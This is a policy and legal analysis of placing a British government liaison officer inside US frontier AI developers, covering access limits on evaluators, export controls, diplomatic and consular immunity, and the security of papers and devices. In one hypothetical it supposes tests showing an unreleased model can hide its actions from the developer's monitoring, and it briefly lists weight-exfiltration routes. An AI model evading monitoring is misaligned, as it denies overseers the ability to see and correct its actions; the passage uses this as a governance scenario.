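| Explaining the limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how the limits affected their conclusions |

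OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Its ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will give the full version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone outside the company's management will read them.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI chose good evaluators but has not kept its September promise of employee-level access. That seems right. The list of approved employees is a poor arrangement for an investigator, who needs to hear from people the company would not have picked. But it helps a liaison officer in one way, by making clear who is authorized to disclose company information. An officer could reasonably accept such a list for confidential documents while insisting on being free to talk to anyone about everything else.

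### What METR learned and what it could publish

The first large product of METR's stay at Anthropic appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people there for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

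In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

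On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact this review too, but METR was able to describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

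METR had also seen a private version of the risk report, which differed from the public one on an important point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a doubling, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. An official in London with only the public report would not have known how close to a doubling Anthropic thought it was.

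This is good evidence that access to internal documents matters, but weaker evidence that an officer needs to work in the building, since Anthropic could have sent METR the private report over a secure connection and held the interviews by video. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier assessment for which METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

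### How an officer's terms would differ

A liaison officer reports to a government and does not need to publish anything, so some of these restrictions would not apply. Anthropic redacted METR's report because competitors could read it. Anthropic could in principle let a British officer send the same evidence to London in confidence.

An American developer such as Anthropic would first want to know who in London would read the officer's report. RUSI reports that a group of British firms, including BAE Systems, plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model for Britain. Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors, is also based in London. The developer could reasonably worry that a report on its training methods would pass from AISI to another department, and then to a company the department wanted to help.

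Britain could offer a short list of named readers and promise not to pass the information to any company. For the most sensitive material, the officer could read documents on site and report only conclusions, much as METR did in public. This would make the reports less useful, because a minister might not accept an alarming conclusion without seeing the evidence. But without such promises, the officer would probably get a polite briefing from the company's policy team, which would be worse.

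Britain should be more reluctant than METR to let the developer read or edit its officer's reports before they go to London. METR can tell the public when a company has removed something, and its readers can adjust for that. If the developer could edit the officer's reports, officials in London would be relying on the company's version of events, which they could get without an officer there.

### When showing something counts as exporting it

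Even a developer that wants to be completely open with the officer may need a licence from the US government. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control certain technology as well as physical goods. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the release is treated as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Showing the person a document or explaining its contents aloud can count as a release.

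The rule generally does not cover published research. For anything else, whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the person's country. Britain is a close ally, so a company would probably need fewer licences for a British officer than for most others. But the Commerce Department can add restrictions quickly, and it can impose one on a single company by letter.

This rule conflicts with American accreditation policy. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the export rules, so in principle a British researcher with a green card could look at controlled technology without a licence, but the State Department would not normally accept that researcher as a diplomat. A civil servant sent from London could normally be accredited but would need a licence to see the technology. The green card would not cover the researcher's reports to London, because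 sending controlled technology there is an export regardless of who wrote the report.

The developer and the officer should agree which subjects need a licence before the posting begins. Otherwise the developer's lawyers will tend to treat every technical conversation as a possible violation, and its engineers will learn to avoid the officer.

### The interventions of June to October 2026

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent the company an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. RUSI attributes the order to concern about technologies essential to national security and a dispute over a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

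The directive went further than the ordinary deemed-export rule, which covers the release of technology and would not usually stop a foreigner from using a finished product. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it temporarily withdrew the models much more widely (Tech Diplomacy Now, *Frontier AI Access Restrictions Become a Global Policy Issue*, 2026). Allied governments asked Washington how the restrictions would affect their citizens, researchers and companies.

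Anthropic would have had a weak case for exempting a British liaison officer when it could not keep its own British engineers on the system.

The administration restored access only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The article also cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners given early access to their cybersecurity models. A White House official said participation was voluntary and the government did not approve releases, but CNBC's two sources described something closer to a requirement.

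The restrictions extended to AISI in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to the British testers. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the Opus 5.5 launch was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

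The likely reason was a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to let American testers go first. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model".

Unlike the June directive, this was only a request, and no public account of it mentions a legal order or a penalty. Anthropic still appears to have complied. It had recently lost access to its own market for weeks, so it had good reason not to test whether it could refuse.

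On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Britain may well have recovered its access, but a newspaper report gives it little to rely on. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded when the Reuters version appeared in The Straits Times. That version doesn't make clear whether AISI would get Mythos 5.1, and it mentions no written commitment that would stop the White House from making the same request about the next model.

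In the weeks after the reported reversal, the outside access that developers announced went to private organisations. Neither METR's expanded role at Anthropic nor OpenAI's four agreements put a government official inside a company.

### Needing permission from both the company and its government

A foreign officer needs permission from both the developer and the host state, and either can withdraw its permission without the other's agreement. The developer can shorten the list of approved employees or stop answering questions, and the US government can order the developer to cut off access to the models.

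The two permissions are also linked. A developer that needs Washington's goodwill for its next release will not want to defend a British officer against Washington, whatever it has promised London. Britain would therefore gain more from a clear commitment by the US government than from generous terms with the company. If the White House openly supported the posting, the developer would find it easier to agree and have less reason to be cautious afterwards.

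Washington could make its commitment in a licence or an exchange of letters that names the officer, lists the kinds of information the developer may share and exempts the officer from general bans on foreign nationals. The document should also set a notice period for withdrawal, with an exception for emergencies. If the United States refuses to exempt anyone from a future national security order, Britain could at least ask it to promise to consult the embassy before the order takes effect.

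A resident officer might keep more access under an export-control order than a remote testing team would. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI could not test it. An officer in the building might also have lost access to the model, but could still have attended meetings and asked about matters outside the export controls, such as how the company investigates incidents or who can stop a release.

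The agreement should require the developer to tell the officer promptly when a government order or request has reduced the officer's access, unless the law forbids it. Transluce has a version of this right with OpenAI, since it can publish what the company declined to show it. Without such a clause, the officer may report to London for weeks without knowing that the developer has started withholding information.

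## Immunity from arrest and lawsuits

An officer with good access will learn things that the developer or the US government would rather keep from the UK. If the officer reports them, the developer or the US government might go to court, and the outcome would depend mostly on the officer's legal status. A full diplomat has very strong protection. Consular status, which looks the most practical for a posting in San Francisco, gives much less, and a researcher whom AISI hires locally may have none.

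### What protects a diplomat

Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, the host state may not arrest or detain a diplomat, and it must take appropriate steps to prevent attacks on the diplomat's person, freedom or dignity. This protection, called inviolability, also covers the diplomat's home and papers. However, the International Law Commission's 1958 *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* accepts that people may defend themselves against a diplomat and that, in exceptional circumstances, the authorities may prevent a diplomat from committing a crime. The police could presumably stop a diplomat from carrying a server out of the developer's building, but they could not detain the diplomat afterwards.

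Article 31 covers the courts. A serving diplomat has complete immunity from criminal prosecution, however serious the crime, and does not have to testify as a witness. Immunity from civil suits and administrative proceedings is nearly as broad, with three exceptions:

- claims over land or buildings that the diplomat owns privately in the host state
- claims over an inheritance in which the diplomat has a private role, such as executor or heir
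- claims over professional or commercial activity outside the diplomat's official functions.

The only exception the developer could hope to use is the one for commercial activity, which American courts read narrowly. They generally take it to mean trade or business for personal profit, according to the draft restatement of US law, *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises*. Transnational Litigation Blog's *SDNY Rejects Immunity for Former Diplomat in Trafficking Case* describes a leading example, in which a domestic worker sued a member of the Jordanian embassy in Washington over low pay and long hours. The appeals court agreed with the State Department that hiring household help was part of daily life, not a business.

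Under Article 32, only Britain could waive its officer's immunity, and it would have to do so expressly. If it waived immunity from a civil suit and the developer won, the developer would need a second waiver before it could seize any of the officer's property. A diplomat who starts a lawsuit also loses immunity from closely connected counterclaims. If the developer accused an officer of leaking and the officer sued for defamation, the developer could therefore bring a counterclaim over the leak.

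The State Department's policy is to ask the sending state to waive a diplomat's immunity whenever a prosecutor says they would bring charges if not for that immunity. If the crime is serious and the sending state refuses, the department requires the diplomat to leave the country.

### Technical staff, local residents and former diplomats

Under Article 37, an embassy's administrative and technical staff have the same protection from arrest and prosecution as diplomats, but they are immune from civil suits only for acts in the course of their duties. An AI specialist would not necessarily belong to this group, despite the word "technical". In American practice the group includes clerical workers, office managers and security personnel, while anyone the United States accepts as an attaché is a diplomat.

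Article 38 gives less protection to diplomats and staff who are citizens or permanent residents of the host state. If the United States accepted one of its own citizens or permanent residents as a British diplomat, that person would have immunity only for official acts. The treaty guarantees no immunity to technical staff in the same position, who get only what the host state chooses to grant.

Most of a diplomat's immunity ends when they leave the country after a posting, or after a reasonable period for leaving, which the United States generally takes to be 30 days. But under Article 39(2), immunity for official acts continues indefinitely. An American appeals court has limited this to acts "directly imputable to the state or inextricably tied to a diplomat's professional activities". On that basis, courts have allowed lawsuits accusing former diplomats of mistreating their domestic workers.

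### What protects a consular officer

A consular officer has roughly the same protection as a former diplomat, plus some protection from arrest. Under Article 43 of the 1963 *Vienna Convention on Consular Relations*, courts and administrative authorities have no jurisdiction over acts a consular officer performs in exercising consular functions. This immunity continues after the posting ends. Even for official acts, it does not cover claims over vehicle accidents or contracts that the officer did not sign as an agent of the sending state.

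The host state can arrest a consular officer before trial only for a "grave crime" and only if a judge or other competent judicial authority authorizes it. An officer who faces criminal charges must appear in court. A court may also call a consular officer as a witness, but it cannot punish one who declines, and the officer does not have to testify about official work or produce official documents.

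### Three justifications for immunity

The International Law Commission identified three theories behind diplomatic immunity. One is extraterritoriality, which treats an embassy's premises as a sort of extension of the sending state's territory. Under this theory, the British officer's desk at an American company would be treated as part of Britain. The theory is a fiction even for embassies, since the land under them remains subject to local property law. It can't justify immunity for an officer at a developer, because a company has no sovereignty over its building to give away.

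Under the representative theory, a mission personifies the sending state, so a court that tried its envoy would be putting one sovereign on trial before another. This makes some sense for an ambassador but applies poorly to a technical specialist discussing test results with a company, which is not a sovereign and does not owe Britain the respect that states owe each other as equals. An officer attached to an embassy would share a little of its representative character, but that would come from Britain's relations with the US government, not from the officer's work with the developer.

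The commission relied mostly on functional necessity, the principle that officials need immunity to do their work, where existing practice gave no clear answer. This is also the treaty's main reason for immunity. It can cover an officer at a company because it depends on the work rather than its location or the official's rank. But it justifies only as much immunity as the work requires, and an officer can read a safety report without being immune from a landlord's claim for unpaid rent.

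### What a liaison officer needs protection from

The officer needs some protection from the US government. The Economic Espionage Act covers so much of what happens inside a developer that a prosecutor could threaten charges over an awkward report, and even an innocent officer would then start to leave things out of reports. A British officer is unlikely to face such a threat, but an Indian or Brazilian officer under the same rules might get less benefit of the doubt.

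Lawsuits by third parties are also a risk. If someone sued the developer over harm that one of its models caused, their lawyers would want to question a foreign official who had sat beside the safety team for a year. Immunity from testifying protects the developer more than the officer here, since without it a careful company would tell the officer almost nothing. Britain can waive this immunity too, so the developer should ask it to promise not to.

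Finally, the developer might sue the officer for breaking a confidentiality agreement or misusing trade secrets. Even a weak claim could take up months of the officer's time and discourage the next officer from reporting bad news. The officer needs protection from such claims when they concern official reporting, but probably not when they concern private conduct.

### The officer reports a safety problem

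Suppose the British officer reads internal test results showing that an unreleased model can hide its actions from the developer's monitoring. The agreement with the developer lets the officer report conclusions to London, but not the test data. Officials in London find the conclusion hard to believe, so the officer sends them the data. The developer finds out and sues the officer in San Francisco for breach of confidence and misuse of trade secrets.

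If the officer is a diplomat, the court will dismiss the case. The State Department confirms the officer's status, and the judge has to accept its confirmation. The commercial exception does not apply because the officer made no money. Britain could waive immunity, but it has little reason to, since the officer was answering its questions.

A consular officer has to show that sending the data was part of their consular functions. Those functions include reporting home on commercial and scientific life, but the developer would argue that they do not include breaking a confidentiality agreement. FindLaw's *What a Consular Officer Is Authorized to Do* gives a good reply to arguments of this kind by pointing out that consular immunity would add nothing if it covered only lawful acts, since people do not need immunity for those. The 1963 convention also requires consular officers to obey local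 law "without prejudice" to their immunities, which suggests that the immunities cover some unlawful acts. The officer would probably win, but would have to argue the point in court first.

The exception for contracts could cause the officer more trouble. Technology companies often ask visitors to sign a confidentiality agreement at the front desk. If the officer signs one in their own name, the developer may be able to sue them over it, because consular immunity does not cover contracts that an officer makes personally. Britain could argue that the officer was implicitly acting as its agent. It would be safer for Britain to sign any confidentiality agreement itself and tell the officer not to sign any.

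A member of the embassy's technical staff would face the same argument about official duties as the consular officer, but without the exception for contracts.

### If AISI recruited the officer locally

If the officer were a researcher with a green card whom AISI hired in San Francisco, the State Department would probably not accredit them as a diplomat. They would then have to rely on the common-law immunity that American courts sometimes give to people who act for foreign governments. If the department made an exception and accredited them, their immunity would cover only official acts, and they would have to make much the same argument as the consular officer.

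A lawsuit by Elliott Broidy, a former Republican fundraiser, shows how uncertain that is. Broidy accused a group of lobbyists and public relations agents of helping Qatar spread material that hackers had stolen from his computers. His claims included one under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (D.C. Circuit, 2021). The defendants said they were immune because they had worked for a foreign state, but the court disagreed. Steptoe's *DC Circuit Rejects Common Law Immunity Claims By Private Contractors* says the limits on such claims are especially strict when the foreign government has not asked the State Department to recognise the immunity. An AISI employee would have a better case than a hired lobbyist, and Britain would presumably ask. Still, this officer has less protection than a colleague from London and, unlike that colleague, has a home and savings in California that the developer could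 pursue.

### If the officer moves between AISI and the developer

Suppose instead that the officer came from London as a diplomat, sent the data, and a year later left government to work for the developer. Immunity for official acts still covers sending the data. The developer probably cannot remove that immunity through an employment contract, because only Britain can waive it. But if the employee then phones a former AISI colleague to warn about another model, that call is not an official act, and the developer can sue over it as it could with any other employee.

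A move in the other direction, from the company to the government, could be worse for the company. One federal court in California has held that the commercial exception does not cover business that a diplomat did before being appointed, and American courts have dismissed cases against people who gained immunity after the case began. If Britain appointed a former employee as a diplomat during a dispute with a developer, the developer might therefore have to wait until the posting ended to sue. This gives the developer another good reason to insist on approving the officer.

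### The officer passes secrets to a British competitor

In a worse case, the officer copies details of the developer's training methods and sends them to an AI company in Britain. Suppose first that the officer does this for money, without the British government's knowledge.

If the officer is a diplomat, the United States cannot prosecute unless Britain waives immunity, which in this case it might well do. The developer could try to sue under the commercial exception, since selling secrets looks like business for personal profit, but it would have to prove that the exception applied. Broidy failed to do so in another of his lawsuits over the hacking, against the diplomat Jamal Benomar. According to the law blog Letters Blogatory, Broidy alleged that Benomar was a secret agent whom Qatar had paid to take part. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in 2019 that once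 defendants show they are diplomats, the plaintiff must prove an exception on the balance of probabilities. According to Justia's summary of *Broidy Capital Management LLC v. Benomar* (2019), Broidy had not produced evidence of commercial activity, and the court upheld the dismissal. The developer would likewise need evidence of payment early in the case, when it would be hardest to get.

A consular officer who sells a developer's secrets has no immunity, because selling secrets is not a consular function. The developer can sue the officer, and stealing trade secrets is probably a grave enough crime to allow arrest before trial. Technical staff have partial immunity. The developer can sue them, but the United States cannot prosecute them without a waiver.

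| Officer's status | The developer sues over the report to London | The officer sells secrets to a competitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomat | Immune | No prosecution without a waiver; a suit only if the developer proves commercial activity |
| Embassy technical staff | Immune if reporting was part of the job | No prosecution without a waiver; the developer can sue |
| Consular officer | Probably immune, except perhaps under a personal confidentiality agreement | Prosecution and a suit are both possible |
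| Local recruit without accreditation | Uncertain | Prosecution and a suit are both possible |
| Former diplomat, now at the developer | Immune for reports made during the posting | Prosecution and a suit are both possible |

A consular officer's immunity comes closest to what functional necessity would justify, because it covers official acts, such as reporting to the officer's government, but not private acts, such as a sale for personal gain. Its main weakness is that the US government could still arrest the officer on a serious charge, even if the charge was a pretext. A bilateral agreement could fix this by adding a diplomat's protection from arrest without changing the officer's other immunities.

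If London ordered the officer to obtain the secrets to help a British company, the act is easier to attribute to the state, so a former diplomat who followed orders may keep immunity that one who acted alone would lose. The developer could try suing Britain instead. Broidy also sued Qatar, and the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in San Francisco, upheld the dismissal because Qatar had sovereign immunity, according to Curtis' *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Upholds Qatar's Sovereign Immunity* (2021).

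The officer's immunity does not protect the British competitor, so the developer could still sue it for using the secrets. The developer could also sue the officer in England, because Article 31(4) leaves diplomats subject to their own country's courts. The International Law Commission worried that those courts might not have jurisdiction over what a diplomat did abroad, and considered a rule giving jurisdiction to the court at the seat of the sending state's government. It dropped the idea after objections that each country's own law should settle the matter. English courts would probably have jurisdiction over an officer who normally lived in London, but an American company might be reluctant to sue a British official in a British court.

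### The developer's remedy

The developer could object that it bears the losses from an arrangement between governments. The United States lets some wrongs by foreign diplomats go without a remedy partly because its own diplomats get the same protection abroad, but a developer has no diplomats to protect. If the officer breaks the agreement and sends test data to London, official-act immunity blocks a claim against the officer, and sovereign immunity may block one against Britain. The developer may then have no one to sue, even if the data later leaks to a competitor.

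The chemical industry has faced a similar problem. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, visit private chemical plants to check that nobody is making banned weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they have a diplomat's protection from arrest and lawsuits during the visit, and lasting immunity for official acts. The annex grants these immunities for the sake of the convention and not for the inspectors' personal benefit, which is again the principle of functional necessity. The monitors whom the United States and the Soviet Union posted outside each other's missile plants had similar protection.

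The convention gives little recourse to a company whose secrets an inspector leaks. The OPCW's Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity if the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the convention's work. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the Director-General must discipline anyone who breaks the confidentiality rules. But under the same annex, the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. The annex provides for a commission to settle disputes, but only over breaches that involve both the OPCW and a member state.

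### How American law protects chemical companies

The United States filled much of this gap with a 1998 statute, codified in the part of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under the U.S. Code, the owner of a plant can refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get a warrant from a judge. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, for which the government must show, among other things, that the plant is subject to such inspections and that inspectors chose it by the proper procedure. A challenge inspection, which another member state has requested, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. They may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it, and no sample may go to a laboratory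 outside the United States.

If an inspector causes harm, the company can sue the US government, which cannot plead sovereign immunity. The company can claim damages for a wrongful act or compensation for the taking of its property, including its secrets. It must give a year's notice of a claim for taken property, and the government must spend that year seeking redress by diplomatic and other means. The company must then make a prima facie case that an inspector took or revealed its proprietary information without permission. If it does, the government must disprove the claim.

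This shift in the burden of proof is valuable because a company can rarely prove how a secret got out. The court also considers whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. Such an appearance would be weaker evidence of a leak in AI, where ideas spread quickly through published papers and people changing jobs.

The statute then provides for lawsuits and sanctions against those responsible. The Attorney General can sue a foreign country that directed one of its nationals to misuse an inspection and refuses to reimburse the United States. The company can sue foreign people or businesses that received or used its property. An inspector whose acts made the US government liable faces sanctions for at least ten years, as does any foreign business that knowingly encouraged the leak. A foreign government that did so faces at least five years of sanctions,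 although the President can waive them for national security reasons. The sanctions can end early if the person, business or country pays full compensation. In some cases the United States must also refuse visas to the people involved and to their spouses and minor children.

The U.S. Code also sets a prison term of up to five years for OPCW employees and current or former US government employees who wilfully disclose protected information. An inspector would still be immune from prosecution for official acts unless the Director-General waived that immunity. Before the convention came into force, states were already discussing how their courts might use such a waiver, according to a paper from the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW.

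*Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015), a legal study of the OPCW's immunities, found that they had led to almost no legal conflicts. This is encouraging, but it probably means the American compensation rules have rarely been tested.

### Who should pay if a liaison officer leaks

American taxpayers cover companies' losses from chemical inspections because a company cannot ultimately refuse inspectors who have a warrant. A developer that hosts a British officer has chosen to, so Congress would have little reason to insure it against losses the officer causes. The potential losses are also larger, because much of what a liaison officer would come to see is research data, and the law keeps most such data from chemical inspectors.

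Britain is the more obvious source of compensation. In its agreement with the developer, it could accept liability for unauthorized disclosures by its officer and waive its own sovereign immunity for those claims, which American law allows. The officer would stay immune for official acts, but the developer could sue Britain. Britain could also adopt the American burden of proof, so that if a secret the officer had seen turned up at a competitor, Britain would have to show that it came from somewhere else. It could also promise to waive the officer's personal immunity in any case of selling secrets, since it should not want to protect an officer who does that.

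The amount of compensation would be the hardest term to settle. A training method could be worth billions of dollars, so the British Treasury would want a cap on its liability, and the developer would probably think any cap too low. They would also have to agree on what counts as a loss. If the officer sends test data to London against the rules and it later reaches a competitor, Britain should pay. If the data stays in London and the only consequence is that ministers learn the model is dangerous, the developer has lost little that it was entitled to keep, and the agreement should bar it from claiming damages over the ministers' reaction.

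## Protecting papers, devices and office space inside a company building

Immunity can keep an officer out of court, but it is little help once someone has read the officer's notes or copied the laptop. The Vienna Convention therefore protects an embassy's rooms, files and messages as well as its staff. A developer, however, would want to search the laptop because the officer could use it to take company secrets out of the building.

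### What the host state may not enter or open

Under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention, agents of the host state may not enter a mission's premises without the consent of the head of the mission. They may not search or seize the furniture or other property inside, and the host must protect the premises from intrusion. As Denza notes, these rules apply even in an emergency or when the embassy is abusing its protection. Under Article 1(i), the premises can be part of a building, regardless of who owns it.

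Article 24 protects the mission's archives and documents "at any time and wherever they may be", so an official file left in a taxi is still inviolable. The host may not seize or inspect it, or let anyone use it in legal proceedings. Article 30 extends similar protection to a diplomat's home, private papers and correspondence.

Under Article 27, the host must allow and protect the mission's official messages, including coded ones. The host may not open or detain the diplomatic bag, the marked package in which an embassy sends documents and equipment. The bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, but the host has no way to check.

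Denza considers secure communication probably the most essential diplomatic immunity, given the purpose of diplomatic missions. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a liaison officer, whose main job is to report.

An officer attached to the San Francisco consulate would get somewhat less protection. The 1963 convention protects consular archives just as fully, but it protects only the part of the premises used exclusively for consular work, and the authorities can assume consent to enter in a fire. If they have serious reason to suspect a consular bag, they can ask Britain to open it in front of them and send it back if Britain refuses. The 1963 convention has no equivalent of the diplomatic convention's Article 30 for a career consul's home and private papers, so the officer should keep work notes separate from private papers and mark the notes as consular documents.

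### Whether a room at the developer becomes part of the embassy

If the officer were a diplomat, a locked room that only British staff used might well count as mission premises, but a desk in an open-plan office probably would not.

The developer should hope that the British room does not count as embassy premises. If it did, and someone hid a stolen server there, the FBI could not enter to retrieve it without the ambassador's permission. A court could not enforce an eviction order, and even the developer's own equipment in the room would be immune from search. The US government is unlikely to want embassy premises inside an AI company either.

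The two governments and the developer should therefore agree in writing that the officer's workspace is not mission premises. Britain would lose little, because Article 24 protects the official papers on the desk anyway.

### The argument over radio transmitters in 1961

States have worried before about foreign equipment they could not inspect. According to Denza, probably the most controversial issue at the 1961 Vienna conference was whether an embassy had a right to install and use a wireless transmitter. Only technologically advanced states had transmitters at the time, and other states feared that embassies would use them to broadcast propaganda or break international telecommunications rules from inside buildings the host could not enter.

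A committee of the whole conference voted, against the wishes of all the major states, that an embassy would need the host's consent for a transmitter and "proper arrangements" for using it under local law and international regulations. As a compromise, the conference dropped the second condition, which might have implied a right of inspection. Article 27 requires only consent. A host can refuse a transmitter but cannot enter the embassy to inspect one it has approved.

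The diplomatic bag caused a similar argument. Under the older custom, a host that suspected a bag could challenge the courier. The sending state then had to take the bag back unopened or let officials of both states supervise an inspection. After a long debate, the International Law Commission decided not to keep this rule, and the conference agreed.

A liaison officer's laptop or phone poses a greater risk to a developer than an embassy's transmitter posed to its host state. The transmitter could send out what embassy staff already knew, but a laptop or phone in a developer's office can also record what happens around it.

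### Why a developer wants to search everything

Security specialists already treat people like the liaison officer as a risk. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a list of attack routes from a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The list includes maliciously placed portable devices and "organizationally approved access", and a foreign official with a badge and a laptop could open both routes.

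*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators undergo security screening, have access only to what their task requires, and use logins that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators would log and review sessions, and the most sensitive work would be done in computing environments that block exports. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data. Google supported the project, which did not consider access by government regulators. A developer would probably still start from much the same list for a British officer.

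Hurel and colleagues rate test results, which the officer would most want to see, as high-risk for accidental exposure. They rate training data as high-risk for the same reason, and also because knowledge of training methods could help a rival reproduce the model's abilities. They also describe how Meta's full LLaMA model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent in 2023 after Meta gave it to approved outside researchers.

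Much stricter controls may be coming. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for resisting the world's most capable states, whose operations are comparable to a thousand experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. Protected information would stay in "Red Zones", which would normally have no windows and would ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. An escort would stay with anyone who lacked the highest clearance and log everything that person did.

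The escort would probably hinder the officer more than the loss of a phone, because an engineer with doubts about a model is unlikely to voice them to a foreign official while a colleague stands by taking notes.

Under the draft, hardware would also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying out a whole model would take too long to be practical. The limit would not stop an officer's reports, which are tiny by comparison, or a stolen training method, which might fit on a page. If someone inside had already copied the weights onto a hard drive, the drive could bypass the limit and leave the building in a diplomatic bag, which the US authorities could not open.

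These are plans for 2028 or 2029. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 of the five security levels and moving to level 3, which is meant to protect against insiders and fairly advanced criminal groups. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes companies' approaches to security as inconsistent. Britain would therefore need to negotiate separately with each developer, and each agreement should cover what happens to the officer's access when the company tightens its security.

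### What the United States owes and what the developer must promise

Suppose a guard at the developer's exit asks to look through the officer's British laptop. The San Francisco police could not search it because it holds official files, but the guard works for a company, and the treaty does not bind companies. If the guard takes the laptop by force, Britain can complain to the US government, which has a duty to protect official communications. The complaint would be much stronger if the guard had acted at the FBI's request, because the search would then be the US government's own. Most likely, though, the guard would let the officer leave and the developer would cancel the officer's badge.

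The developer can also make a search a condition of entering the building. The officer should not agree to this at the front desk, because the protection of official files belongs to Britain rather than to the officer. Britain and the developer need to settle the question of searches beforehand by contract.

| | The US government's duty to a diplomatic mission | What Britain would need from the developer |
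| --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | Stay out, if the room counts as mission premises | Rules on when guards, cleaners and technicians may enter |
| Notes and files | Do not seize or inspect them | A promise not to read, copy or photograph them |
| Messages to London | Allow and protect them, including in code | Permission to send them from the building, or to leave and send them elsewhere |
| Diplomatic bag | Do not open or detain it | Agreement on whether it may enter the building at all |

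The developer could reasonably ban diplomatic bags from the building. The officer does not need to pack one there, and the treaty's protection would still apply once the officer was back at the consulate.

Article 36 of the treaty has a milder rule for other items. The host may inspect a diplomat's personal baggage only if it has serious grounds to think the baggage contains something improper, and the diplomat or a representative must be present. The contract could let guards search the officer's coat and bag on the same terms but exclude official papers. If the company suspected an official device, it could use the old rule for diplomatic bags, under which Britain would either open the device in front of both sides or take it away for good.

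### Keeping British equipment outside the building

The simplest compromise is for the officer to leave British devices at the consulate, which already has legal protection for its files and communications. The officer would spend the day at the developer without a phone or laptop, then return to the consulate to write the report. A separate office of the Washington embassy would need US consent.

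The officer would then have to remember technical details for hours, and an urgent warning might have to wait for a trip across the city. The officer would also be tempted to spend more and more time at the consulate, where the working computer is, and so miss the casual conversations that justify a desk at the developer.

The developer's remaining risk is that the officer will disclose what they remember. Searches can't prevent this, and the company already accepts the same risk whenever an employee leaves for a competitor.

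The draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows for "Black Zones" in the same building, which have no network connection to protected information. The officer could instead keep a British laptop at a desk there and leave it behind before entering a Red Zone. This would save the trip to the consulate, but the developer would have to accept a device that might pick up conversations near the desk.

### Reading on the developer's computers and writing on British paper

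If the officer needs to study documents closely, the developer could provide a computer, log every search and block downloads. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has provided computers for METR's team. The officer would take notes by hand in a notebook marked as the property of the British government. Article 24 or its consular equivalent would protect the notebook from the US authorities.

The officer would lose privacy, because the log would show which files the officer opened and how often. From this the developer could often guess what worried London before London raised it. The developer would also own the log, and an American court could probably order it to produce the log. The officer should therefore never use the developer's computer to draft a report, or ask the developer's AI model to summarise the notes.

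The developer would have to let the officer take a notebook out of the building unread. The officer could copy a valuable training method by hand, but not a model's weights, so the arrangement protects the developer's largest asset quite well.

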